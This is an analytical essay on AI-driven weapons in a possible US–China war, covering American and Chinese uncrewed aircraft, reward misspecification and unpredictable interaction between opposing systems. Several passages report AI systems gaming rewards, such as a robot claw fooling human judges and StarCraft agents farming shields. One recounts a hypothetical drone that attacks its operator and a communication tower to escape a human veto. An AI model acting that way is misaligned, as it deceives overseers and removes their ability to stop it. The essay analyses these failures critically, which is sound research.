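# AI-driven weapons in a US–China war: unintended targets and unpredictable interaction between opposing systems

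## The weapons, the two militaries and the terms of the debate

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human action once someone activates it. The United States and China are both developing aircraft, drones and defences that fit this description to some degree, and the two countries could fight a war, with Taiwan as the most likely setting. Two forces of this kind have never fought each other, so claims about a war between them rest on experiments, simulations, argument and analogies with other automated systems, plus some evidence from other battlefields.

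An invented case illustrates the two main dangers. Suppose that, some years from now, four uncrewed American jets patrol over the Taiwan Strait to protect a crewed radar plane further east. Four uncrewed Chinese jets patrol the other side to protect a group of ships. Both militaries are jamming radio signals, so neither formation can reach its commanders. An airliner with a dead transponder turns back towards Taipei and crosses the American sector. The jets' software scores its speed and heading as a threat to the radar plane, and one of the jets shoots it down. The American commanders wanted the radar plane protected and assumed that airliners were off limits, but the software chose targets by threat score alone.

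In the same scenario without the airliner, the American jets turn to get a better view of the Chinese formation. The Chinese software classifies the turn as the start of an attack, spreads its aircraft out and switches on their targeting radars. The American software classifies those radar signals as the last step before a missile launch and fires first. All the machines have worked as designed, and neither government has decided to open fire.

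The loss of the airliner is a case of goal misspecification. The commanders' intended objective included limits too obvious to state, but the system pursued a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that objective. The exchange of missiles has a different cause. Two systems that had never interacted before triggered actions in each other that neither side chose.

Deterrence theorists distinguish two kinds of unwanted escalation, and Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, applies both to a US–China crisis. Accidental escalation starts with an event nobody intended, while inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act whose effect on the other side the actor did not foresee. Sacks imagines a naval blockade of uncrewed vessels left permanently in autonomous mode and programmed to engage any foreign craft that comes within a set distance. If a navigation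 fault led one of the vessels to sink a freighter well outside that distance, and fighting followed, the escalation would be accidental. If the owner announced the switch to autonomous mode to deter an enemy, and the enemy mistook the announcement for the start of an attack and struck the blockade, the escalation would be inadvertent.

The missile exchange over the strait is harder to classify, but on balance it fits the inadvertent kind better than the accidental kind. Although no person chose the shot, nothing malfunctioned, and commanders on both sides had deliberately sent out jets with permission to fire. They did not foresee how the other side's software would interpret them.

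### Degrees of autonomy

Weapons that steer themselves towards a target are more than a century old. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on defence policy at the Pentagon, trace them to 1916, when the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. presented an "electric dog" that chased light and promised that the same principle would guide boats and torpedoes. In Vietnam, American aircraft dropped bombs that steered themselves onto bridges people had chosen. In the 1980s the US Army fielded Patriot, an air-defence missile system, and the US Navy fielded the Close-In Weapon System, a gun that defends a ship at short range. Both can detect an incoming threat and fire at it faster than any person could. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

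Horowitz and Kahn conclude that autonomy is a spectrum, and that the useful question is how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. The ship's gun, for example, meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system when its crew leaves it in automatic mode, because nobody then approves the individual shot. Yet it protects one ship against fast objects that are already close. An uncrewed jet ordered to search a hundred kilometres of airspace for an hour and attack whatever counts as a hostile aircraft would meet the same definition, and far more could change between activation and the shot.

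The lack of an agreed definition causes practical problems. One person may use "autonomous weapon" to mean a cruise missile that can navigate without GPS, while another means a machine that decides by itself whom to kill. Negotiators in Geneva took up the issue a decade ago and have only recently agreed on how to characterise such weapons, but not yet on how to define them. Horowitz and Kahn also attribute part of the public break in 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to the difference between the company's term, "fully autonomous weapons", and the Pentagon's, "autonomous weapon systems".

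A military operation goes through two stages before anyone uses a weapon. Leaders first decide to start the operation. Staffs then work out what to attack, and some militaries use AI decision-support systems at this stage. This software recommends targets or actions to people, who decide whether to go ahead. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used one such system, the Maven Smart System, during Operation Epic Fury. After these stages, an operator uses a particular weapon against a target, and that weapon may have a great deal of autonomy or none.

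The separation matters when something goes wrong. If decision-support software puts a school on a target list and a tired officer approves it, an ordinary guided bomb with no autonomy will destroy the school. The case of the airliner over the strait belongs to the last stage, because the attacking jet itself picked the target. But a weapon's autonomy depends on its orders as well as its software, and people had already made the most important decision when they sent the jets into heavy jamming with permission to shoot.

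### How a weapon acquires its behaviour

Engineers have three main ways to give a weapon its behaviour, and a single weapon can combine all of them.

The oldest method is to write rules by hand. A defensive gun might be programmed to fire at any object that approaches faster than a certain speed on a path that will bring it within a certain distance of the ship. An engineer can read such a rule and work out what the gun will do with any given input, but cannot list in advance every input the gun will receive in a crowded sea.

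Rules work badly for recognition because nobody can write down what distinguishes a tank from a lorry in every light and at every angle, so developers train a classifier instead. They collect images, radar returns or sonar recordings, label each one, and let an algorithm adjust the classifier's internal numbers until it makes few errors on the labelled examples. The classifier then gives each new image a score, such as 0.93 for "hostile", and somebody has to choose the score above which the weapon may act.

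A classifier with a high success rate in testing can still produce mostly false alarms when few of the objects it tracks are hostile. For example, a hypothetical classifier might catch 95% of hostile aircraft and wrongly flag only 2% of the others. Among 1,000 radar tracks of which 10 are hostile, it would flag about 9 or 10 hostile aircraft and about 20 harmless ones, so about two of every three alarms would be false. These rates also hold only while conditions resemble those in the training examples. Engineers call a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use a distribution shift, and an enemy has a strong incentive to cause one through paint, jamming or disguise.

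Reinforcement learning goes further, because it can produce a whole way of fighting. In this method software learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, where it receives a numerical reward that tells it how well it did. What it learns is a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. Formally, training searches for the policy $\pi$ that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

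$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step of the engagement, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. For air combat, a designer might give 10 points for shooting down an opponent and subtract 10 for losing the aircraft and 0.01 for every second, to discourage delay. Ignoring $\gamma$, a minute spent confirming an aircraft's identity then lowers the total reward by 0.6 points, and it brings no benefit unless the designer has also set a penalty for hitting the wrong aircraft.

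The simulator also needs an opponent. In self-play, the opponent is a copy or variant of the same software, so both sides improve together without human pilots. The drawback for a US–China war is that a policy trained this way has trained only against versions of itself, not against the other country's aircraft.

Engineers express what a commander wants from a weapon through the wording of a rule, the labels on a set of pictures, or the reward and the simulator, and they can get it wrong in any of these. They can read a rule to look for mistakes, but a learned policy may consist of millions of numbers, and they find out what it does mostly by running it.

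Most weapons do not run large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. A drone or missile that may lose its radio link has to run its software on board, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that this calls for narrow functions with clear bounds. Much of the autonomy in existing weapons comes from older AI techniques or from computer vision. They see no clear benefit yet from putting a language model in a weapon, and because such a model can do so many things, a military would have to test the weapon far more before relying on it. So an experiment in which a language model plays a general in a war game has some relevance to software that advises commanders, but is only indirectly relevant to an uncrewed jet whose software does little besides fly the aircraft and fire its weapons.

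### What the United States has built and flown

The most prominent American programme is for collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters and carry out part of the mission themselves. The Air Force has two types, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which began flight tests in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, which followed in October. Both companies won production contracts in June 2026, according to Stassis's *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). For fiscal 2027, the Air Force requested $996.5 million to buy the aircraft and $1.37 billion for further research and development. It plans to have 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032 and eventually 1,000, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* (2026). Both types were still in testing in early December 2026.

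The YFQ-44A and the YFQ-42A have each fired an AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. The YFQ-44A launched an inert one in July. The YFQ-42A launched one in November from an internal weapons bay, which lets the aircraft carry the missile without compromising its stealthy shape. Both fired at digital targets, which exist only as data, as Stassis reported of the July shot and again in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (2026).

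These shots demonstrated that a person can order an uncrewed jet to fire a missile over a data link. According to an Air Force release quoted in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026), the flights leading up to the November shot checked the aircraft's handling, the link to the weapon, and whether the platform carried out its operator's commands precisely. These tests give outsiders almost no evidence of how well a CCA would choose a target, because the Air Force reserves that step for people. It stated in July that the decision to release a weapon stays with a human operator who has command of the aircraft at all times. The operator needs a working link to exercise that command. If an enemy jams the link, the aircraft can only hold its fire or act on permission that someone gave it earlier, and which of the two it does largely determines how autonomous it is.

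Other flights have tested how much of the flying and tactics people can hand over to software. In February, according to the software's maker, Collins Aerospace, the YFQ-42A flew a four-hour mission in autonomy mode under a single operator on the ground (Oxford 2026, *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program*). In October the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical instructions from the cockpit, and the software on board the YFQ-44A turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. According to ExecutiveGov, the demonstration used one uncrewed aircraft, so it did not test how several would coordinate.

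The Air Force is testing more ambitious software on converted fighters, with people close at hand. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2026), announced in July that an AI agent had controlled a modified F-16 in flight, with a human supervising. An AI agent had already flown a dogfight in the jet's predecessor, a one-off test aircraft called the X-62A. In August, Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reported that over eight further X-62A flights, an AI agent intercepted a real T-38 jet 27 times, using data from a heat-seeking sensor mounted under the X-62A.

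The use of a live sensor is notable because test teams usually feed such agents simulated data. Real sensor data is noisy and full of gaps, as New Atlas explains in *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. The flights are therefore some evidence that this kind of software can work outside a simulator. However, the account comes from the maker, a safety pilot was on board, and the agent's task was to reach an intercept position against a single aircraft. Lockheed Martin describes a cycle from simulation through training to flight, which suggests a learned policy, but it does not name the training method.

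American tests have shown missile release on human command and, separately, autonomous manoeuvre against a live aircraft. An uncrewed jet that found a real target by itself and then attacked it would go considerably beyond any of these tests.

CCAs are only part of the spending. Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian report in *US, China race to build AI weapons* (April 2026) that the Pentagon asked for more than $13 billion for autonomous systems in its latest budget, but that the full sum is hard to trace because it is spread across so many programmes. The Army is experimenting with swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another. A photograph in Horowitz and Kahn's essay shows drones synchronising before a swarm flight at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in September 2026.

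### What China has shown

Much of the public evidence about Chinese systems comes from parades, air shows and state media, which reveal more about an aircraft's appearance than about what its software can do. At the military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, China presented new armed reconnaissance drones, wingman drones to fly with crewed fighters, air-superiority drones and uncrewed helicopters for ships. The state-run Global Times credits these aircraft with "autonomous collaboration" in *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention* (Liang, 2026), but a parade cannot test that claim. Three US defence and intelligence officials told Frenkel and colleagues that the Pentagon had still concluded from the display that its own programme for uncrewed combat aircraft was behind. Frenkel and colleagues also found it unclear which country is furthest ahead, since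 budgets are secret and many programmes are still in research.

The best-documented Chinese aircraft is the GJ-11, a stealthy flying-wing drone that appeared at a parade in 2019. In November 2026 state television broadcast what it called the drone's first live-fire strike. The Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026) reported a hit with the first shot and cited an expert who thinks the type has probably reached combat capability. By China's account, the attack was remotely controlled. Cloud hid the target on the first pass, and one of the two operators found it after another circuit and released the weapon, according to UA.News' *China says GJ-11 drone carried out first strike mission*, which summarises reporting by the defence site The War Zone. China has not disclosed how much the GJ-11 can do without its operators or how it exchanges data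 with crewed aircraft, although Newdick's *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (2026) notes that the broadcast presented it as a partner for J-16 and J-20 fighters. It is also unclear what "first" means, since the drone has been making test flights for years.

China is also preparing crewed aircraft to direct uncrewed ones. The J-20S, a two-seat version of its stealth fighter, has a rear-seat operator who can manage formations of drones and assign targets, according to a commentator in the Global Times' *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S* (2026). The F-22 pilot played roughly the same role in the American test in October.

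Feihong, a subsidiary of the state aerospace group CASC, makes the clearest claim of autonomy for a Chinese combat aircraft. It says its FH-97A wingman drone can run its own sequence of detecting and engaging targets once a human operator has authorised the action. How autonomous that makes the drone depends on what the operator authorises. It would be carrying out a human choice if the operator approved one particular aircraft as a target, but it would be a fully autonomous weapon system if the operator approved an attack on any hostile aircraft it found in an area, and jamming its link would not then stop it. For years the public had seen only display models, but by December 2026 there were pictures of the drone taking off from a runway, as Newdick (2026) reported in *China’s FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft*. Photographs also show air force insignia on the fuselage,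 which may mean that the Chinese air force is evaluating the drone, though Newdick does not treat them as proof.

Even less is publicly known about other new aircraft at the Zhuhai air show in December 2026. One stealthy drone has no visible weapons bay or optical sensors, and a Chinese analyst cited by Liang thinks it could be a wingman, a reconnaissance aircraft or merely a training target. A light fighter with crewed and uncrewed versions has been shown publicly only as a pair of models, which Fan and Liang (2026) describe in *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept*.

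Claims about drone swarms go far beyond what has been demonstrated. Two US officials told Frenkel and colleagues that China is developing systems with which dozens of drones could coordinate an attack without human input. A longer version of their report, The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), describes a flight at the 2016 Zhuhai show, where a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison. The destruction of a missile launcher appeared only in an accompanying animated film. Keeping 67 drones in formation is difficult, but it does not require them to find a target or divide several targets among themselves.

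## The case that a weapon may pursue a target nobody intended

A person gave the order to release the weapon in the live missile shots and strikes that the two militaries have publicised for their new uncrewed aircraft. A misspecified goal becomes dangerous when software picks the target. People who take this danger seriously argue that a commander intends far more than any order states, and that engineers can build only a few measurable parts of that intention into a weapon. Software that searches for the highest score on those parts will tend to find actions that score well but that the commander would have forbidden. Better software searches more thoroughly, so on this view progress in AI makes the problem worse unless engineers also get better at writing down what they want.

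A commander might order weapons to silence the air-defence radars along a stretch of coast so that friendly aircraft can get through safely. She assumes the weapons will spare the radar at the civil airport, avoid radars that watch for nuclear missiles, and stop if the governments agree a ceasefire. But the software may receive only a count of the radars that have stopped transmitting and a penalty for each munition used.

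Even careful engineers write such incomplete objectives. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, point out that real tasks have many requirements, often in conflict, so designers settle for a reward that is easier to measure or optimise. They give the example of a video service whose engineers cannot easily measure whether viewers are better off, so they count clicks or hours watched. For a weapon, the unmeasured part of the task includes the political effect of a strike, which may take days to become clear.

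### The proxy and the true value as two functions

Let $A$ be the set of actions a weapon can take in some situation. For each action $a$, let $R(a)$ be the proxy score, meaning the reward that the weapon's software expects from it. Let $V(a)$ be the true value, meaning the score the commander would give the expected results if she knew them all and counted every limit that went without saying. Nobody can write out $V$ in full, which is why engineers use $R$. The objective is misspecified if the two functions rank some pair of actions in opposite orders:

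$$R(a)>R(b)\quad\text{but}\quad V(a)<V(b)$$

Almost any proxy disagrees with the true value somewhere, usually without harm, because the weapon carries out only the action with the highest proxy score. The harm depends on how much true value that one choice gives up:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in A}R(a),\qquad L=\max_{a\in A}V(a)-V(a^{*})$$

The loss $L$ is zero whenever the action with the highest proxy score is truly the best one, even if the two functions differ on every other action.

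Better sensors, longer range or more training let a weapon find actions that a weaker one would miss, which in effect adds members to the set $A$. A larger set can raise the highest proxy score but cannot lower it. The true value of the chosen action can still fall, and it falls a long way if the weapon chooses a new action that scores well but is disastrous.

In a hypothetical example, a drone swarm earns 10 points for each radar it silences and loses 1 point for each munition it uses. It finds two radars. One belongs to a defended air-defence battery, so an attack takes 4 munitions and succeeds with probability 0.4. The other is an undefended early-warning radar, which a single munition would silence with probability 0.9. The commander values the loss of the air-defence radar at +30 but the loss of the early-warning radar at −100, because the other government might interpret it as the start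 of a nuclear attack.

| | Air-defence radar | Early-warning radar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Munitions | 4 | 1 |
| Proxy score | 0.4 × 10 − 4 = 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |
| True score | 0.4 × 30 − 4 = 8 | 0.9 × (−100) − 1 = −91 |

The swarm attacks the early-warning radar, and the loss $L$ is 8 − (−91) = 99. A less capable swarm that never found the radar could not have attacked it.

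Much of the result is due to the defences, which make the air-defence radar hard to attack. The battery has them because both sides expect a fight there. Sites that nobody is supposed to attack, such as hospitals and civil airports, often have no defences. A proxy that rewards easy successes therefore pushes a weapon towards some of the places its commander most wants it to avoid.

An engineer can prevent the disaster in this case with one rule that removes attacks on early-warning radars from $A$, but the rule leaves the reward unchanged. Attacking the air-defence radar still scores 0, the same as staying at home, so the reward doesn't favour carrying out the mission. If the engineer raises the reward to 30 per radar to match the commander's valuation, attacking the air-defence radar scores 8, as it should. But attacking the early-warning radar would then score 26, and only the rule would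 prevent the swarm from doing so.

The rule also works only if the swarm can recognise an early-warning radar. Suppose it finds a third radar, undefended, which its classifier labels as air defence, and one munition would again succeed with probability 0.9. If the probability that this is really an early-warning radar is $q$, the true score of an attack is

$$0.9\,[30(1-q)-100q]-1=26-117q$$

This is negative once $q$ exceeds about 22%. Under the original reward, the proxy score is 8 for any $q$, so the swarm would attack a radar even if there were a 50% chance that it was the wrong kind.

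Finally, a rule against one action leaves other ways to earn the same reward, and the engineer can forbid only those she has thought of. If the software counts a radar as silenced once it stops transmitting, for example, the swarm can earn the reward by bombing the substation that powers the early-warning radar.

### Telling misspecification from other failures

A strike on the early-warning radar could have three different causes, though news reports might describe it as "the AI hit the wrong target" in any of these cases.

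In the example, the swarm identified the early-warning radar correctly and attacked it because the reward made the attack worthwhile. This failure is goal misspecification, so better sensors would only make the swarm more reliable at finding and hitting the radar.

Alternatively, the designers might have written the right objective, including the −100, but the swarm might have learned something else from it. Perhaps every early-warning radar in the simulator stood on a hilltop, and the swarm learned to avoid radars on hilltops. Its behaviour looks perfect in training, but in the war it attacks an early-warning radar on a beach. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Rewriting the reward would not fix it, because the reward was correct and the swarm needed more varied training.

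In a misidentification, the weapon's objective and learned behaviour are both sound, but its classifier mistakes the early-warning radar for an air-defence radar. The remedies are better sensors, better training data or requiring a higher classifier score before the weapon may fire. The false alarms calculated in the previous section, where two of every three "hostile" tracks were harmless, are misidentifications too.

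A real strike could have more than one of these causes at once. For example, misspecification can make misidentification more likely. The sample air-combat reward in the previous section deducted points for time spent confirming an aircraft's identity and gave none for confirming it.

### What the AlphaDogfight Trials showed

The best-documented example from air combat is DARPA's simulated competition, the AlphaDogfight Trials. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials* from the perspective of the organisers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Eight teams built agents to fly a simulated F-16 in one-against-one dogfights. At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled just to fly the aircraft. In August 2020, an agent built by Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin's in the final by 16 kills to 4. It then beat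 a human F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", 5–0. He was a graduate of the Air Force's course for weapons instructors.

Heron trained its agent, Falco, by reinforcement learning for about five weeks, Aviation Week's *DARPA* reported after the final. Falco trained against a league of 102 other agents that differed in their rewards, neural networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. Heron's lead developer credited this variety for Falco's ability to beat any opponent it met, including the human. Falco won by turning hard at the start and shooting at its opponent from the front, with accuracy that commentators called superhuman.

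The simulation made this easier than it would be in the air. The aircraft had no gun. Instead, an agent did damage by holding its opponent inside a one-degree cone that reached 3,000 feet ahead of its nose, so that no team had to teach an agent when to pull the trigger. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's agent, measure the cone as two degrees from edge to edge and give the damage per second at a distance of $d$ feet:

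$$D(d)=\frac{3000-d}{2500}\quad\text{for }500\le d\le 3000$$

The damage was zero at any other distance. A real gun runs out of ammunition after a few seconds of firing, and its shells take time to arrive. The simulator also gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, with no sensor noise. DeMay and colleagues call this perfect information unrealistic.

Air Force safety rules for training forbid pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other or taking gunshots at an angle of more than 135 degrees, which rules out the attacks closest to head-on. The simulator enforced neither limit, and both aircraft routinely broke them, according to the DARPA programme manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek. Banger said that training had made him reluctant to risk a collision or take a nearly head-on shot, and that the agent would exploit this.

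Falco did what its developers had trained it to do, and it scored its damage within the rules that the simulator enforced. The head-on passes came from a gap in the specification, not a bug, so preventing them would have required writing the two limits into the simulator or the reward. Anyone who wanted to fly such an agent close to a real aircraft, as test teams later did with the X-62A, would have needed limits of this kind.

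A malfunction is different from pursuing an unintended target. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. At 50 decisions a second, these differences could grow until a win became a loss. The researchers got consistent results by cutting off the extra decimal places during training.

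Heron's agents also had trouble with the altitude floor, because they had learned a correctly specified objective badly. An aircraft that sank below 1,000 feet lost the fight, yet in the earlier trials the agents hit this floor in almost half of their defensive situations. Heron made avoiding the floor its priority for the final. In the fifth fight, Banger deliberately took the combat down towards the floor, and Falco stayed above it. Developers can sometimes train away a failure of this kind within months once they know about it.

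The breaches of the safety limits are only modest evidence about weapons. The limits protect people in peacetime training and would not apply in a real battle, the organisers mainly wanted to know whether software could dogfight at all, and the human pilot broke the limits too. Still, the trials demonstrate the mechanism in a military setting. Optimisation led the agent to behave in a way that the specification had not ruled out, and this gave it an advantage over a person who had learned to avoid that behaviour.

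### What a reward for air combat looks like

Teams that train such agents want them to win, but an untrained agent almost never does. If only wins were rewarded, it would have almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore use proxies, adding smaller rewards for steps that ought to lead to a win, which is called reward shaping. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping tends to encourage behaviour that is unintended or not in the spirit of the game. They preferred to train their own agents on easier tasks before harder ones, which can avoid the need for shaping.

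Pope and colleagues relied on it. Their agent finished second and also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0 in a match of its own. It switched between three separately trained policies, and two of these, the "shooters", used a reward with four terms:

$$r=r_{\text{track}}+r_{\text{own shot}}+r_{\text{enemy shot}}+r_{\text{floor}}$$

The first term penalizes the aircraft more the further its nose points away from the opponent. The second rewards it for holding the opponent in its damage cone, and the third penalizes it for being in the opponent's cone. The last is a penalty that rises towards 4 as the aircraft sinks through about 1,300 feet, which leaves a margin above the floor.

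The remaining policy's reward also included a bonus for a position behind the opponent and a penalty for getting too close from there. The shooters' rewards did not depend on the direction of approach, so they learned to attack from every direction, including head-on. Lockheed Martin's engineers intended this behavior and used it. If another designer forgot to include a term for direction, the agent would presumably learn the same behavior.

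A Chinese example comes from Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight*, a study mainly from the Harbin Institute of Technology. In their simulator an aircraft with a single missile has to chase an opponent, lock on to it and shoot it down. The reward has five terms:

$$R=R_{\text{distance}}+R_{\text{lock}}+R_{\text{success}}+R_{\text{altitude}}+R_{\text{launch}}$$

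The distance term subtracts one ten-thousandth of the distance to the opponent, and the lock term subtracts ten times the angle between the aircraft's direction of flight and the line to the opponent. Together they favor closing in with the nose pointed at the target. The success term adds 800 when the missile hits. The altitude term subtracts 4 while the aircraft is outside a set altitude range, and the launch term subtracts 6 for firing, to discourage wasted shots.

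The best version of the method hit with its missile every time against opponents that flew straight or weaved, and 96.5% of the time against opponents that circled. But Li and colleagues report that trained agents in their simulator learned to bring the opponent down by ramming as well as by missile. The researchers wanted them to use only the missile, and had arranged the reward so that ramming would not earn the 800 points.

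The reward terms may explain why ramming appeared anyway. The distance and lock penalties shrink as the aircraft flies straight at its opponent, and they stop when the fight ends. None of the five terms penalizes the agent for losing its own aircraft. A person would consider that loss without being told, but the software could learn about it only from the reward. The 800 points did make the missile more rewarding than ramming, so the proxy ranked the two methods correctly despite omitting this loss.

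### Whether stronger optimisation widens the gap

Pan and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure whether more capable agents exploit a faulty reward more. They used four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane shoots enemies along a river. None simulated combat on a realistic scale. They designed nine faulty proxy rewards, trained agents on each, and then scored the agents on the true reward. To vary the agents' ability, they changed the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and in some tests they changed the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

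More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. In one traffic task, software controlled a car that had to merge on to a motorway. The true objective was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks merged the car and slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, so the many cars on the motorway kept their speed but the stopped car made no progress.

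Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in true reward in this way. In four of those five, the drop came suddenly when the network reached a certain size, and behaviour changed at the same point. A designer who had tested only smaller networks would have seen no warning. In most tasks the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, so a proxy that usually agrees with the intended objective can still fail under strong optimisation.

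The study sorts faulty proxies into three kinds, all of which could occur in the radar example. A proxy can give the right considerations the wrong weights. If the engineer deducted 5 points for silencing an early-warning radar instead of forbidding the attack, the attack's proxy score would be 0.9 × (10 − 5) − 1 = 3.5, still higher than the 0 for the air-defence radar. A proxy can also measure the wrong thing, such as radars silenced instead of aircraft that get through safely. Or it can measure the right thing over too small an area, for example if the swarm lost points only for damage inside the zone its own cameras cover.

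The other four proxies did not cause this harm. In one version of Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks shot less, but they flew better and survived much longer, so the game score also rose. Some agents, though, survived by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

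These results are more than four years old and come from small networks. Pan and colleagues wrote the faulty proxies on purpose, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often a weapons engineer would make such a mistake. The experiments do show that a proxy that is tolerable in a weaker system can become harmful in a more capable one.

More recent evidence consists largely of individual cases. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in AI systems, most of them first-hand and newly documented. They distinguish cases with a flawed reward from cases where the environment lacks a constraint, though they concede the line is fuzzy. The radar example belongs to the first group and the AlphaDogfight simulator to the second.

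Two of the accounts concern the same battles in the video game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that recover over time. The agents let the shields recover and then damaged the units again instead of destroying them. In experiments without this extra reward, the agents left the area in which they controlled their units, and the game's built-in software took over and fought the battle for them.

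The shield exploit has a plausible military counterpart. Radar crews sometimes switch off their sets to hide from missiles that home in on the signal. A swarm that earned 10 points whenever a radar switched off could score repeatedly by threatening the same crew without destroying anything.

Human supervision does not automatically close such gaps. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched video clips of a robot claw and judged which clip came closer to showing a successful grasp. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped the judges see depth. An officer watching a drone's camera feed may likewise approve something that looks right only from the camera's angle.

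Dharna and colleagues also argue that foundation models (large general-purpose models trained on internet data) have not removed these problems and can make them worse. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents built on their language models, though not weapons, had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Dharna and colleagues chose their cases for being surprising, so the collection shows that such failures persist across many kinds of AI but not how common they are. They advise developers to test a new objective repeatedly and to distrust it even after extensive experiments.

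### The drone that did not kill its operator

One widely repeated story of this failure describes a military test that never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In the society's summary of the talk, quoted by Willison (2023), a simulated drone has to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator gives the final permission for each strike. Training has rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so when the operator refuses permission, it attacks the operator. In a further passage, quoted by Gizmodo, the drone then loses points for killing the operator and instead destroys the communication tower that the operator uses to stop it.

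Hamilton soon said he had misspoken, according to a Guardian report reposted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023). The society said in a correction, reproduced in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023), that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military and that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. Hamilton maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

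The story is therefore an argument that depends on some strong assumptions. The drone would have to earn points for sites it destroyed without permission. Its training would also have to include the operator and the tower as things it could attack, and it would have to attack them often enough to learn that doing so earned more points. A designer could remove the incentive by giving points only for strikes the operator had approved, because the drone could not get approval after killing the operator. The step from the operator to the tower is more instructive because, as with the substation in the radar example, a rule against one action left another route to the same reward.

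### How far narrow tasks contain the problem

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that military tasks are much narrower than these examples suggest. Commanders can limit a weapon to a certain area, time and type of target. Horowitz and Kahn's point that a weapon's onboard software needs narrow functions with clear bounds supports this reply. Each limit removes actions from $A$. The weapon may still pursue a poor proxy, but it can do nothing worse than the worst action the limits still allow.

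The reply is convincing for a ship's defensive gun, because the gun's range is so short that even a badly chosen rule gives it few opportunities to do anything unrelated to defending the ship. It cannot seek out an early-warning radar, though it can still shoot down a friendly aircraft that comes near.

Limits on area also work well for large fixed sites. If planners know the coordinates of every early-warning radar, they can draw a no-attack zone around each one, and the swarm will need only its own position to stay away, without having to recognise a radar. Jamming of satellite navigation makes that position harder to determine, and a navigation fault like the one in Sacks's imagined blockade could make the zone useless.

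Zones are less useful for things that move. The airliner over the strait had turned back into the patrol area, so a map drawn before take-off could not have excluded it. Many air-defence radars also move, so a swarm that hunts them needs a large area and enough time to search it. A short time limit reduces the chance that an airliner enters the area or a ceasefire begins during the mission, but either can happen within an hour.

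A limit on target type is the weakest of the three, because the weapon has to apply it using its own classifier. If the rule allows attacks only on air-defence radars, the swarm will still attack anything its classifier labels as one. In the invented example, such attacks do more harm than good once the chance of a wrong label passes 22%. The limit turns a misspecification problem into a misidentification problem, which may be progress because developers can measure a classifier's error rate, although distribution shift can raise that rate in use.

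Commanders also choose how tight the limits are, and in a war over Taiwan they would have reasons to loosen them. Under heavy jamming they could not redraw the area after launch, so they might start with a larger one. Any remaining gap in the limits would be more dangerous with a swarm, because all its drones would probably run the same software and could make the same wrong choice within minutes of each other. The reply therefore holds for short-range defence and for attacks on fixed sites in well-mapped areas, but it is much less convincing for an uncrewed jet that searches a hundred kilometres of contested airspace for whatever its software classifies as hostile.

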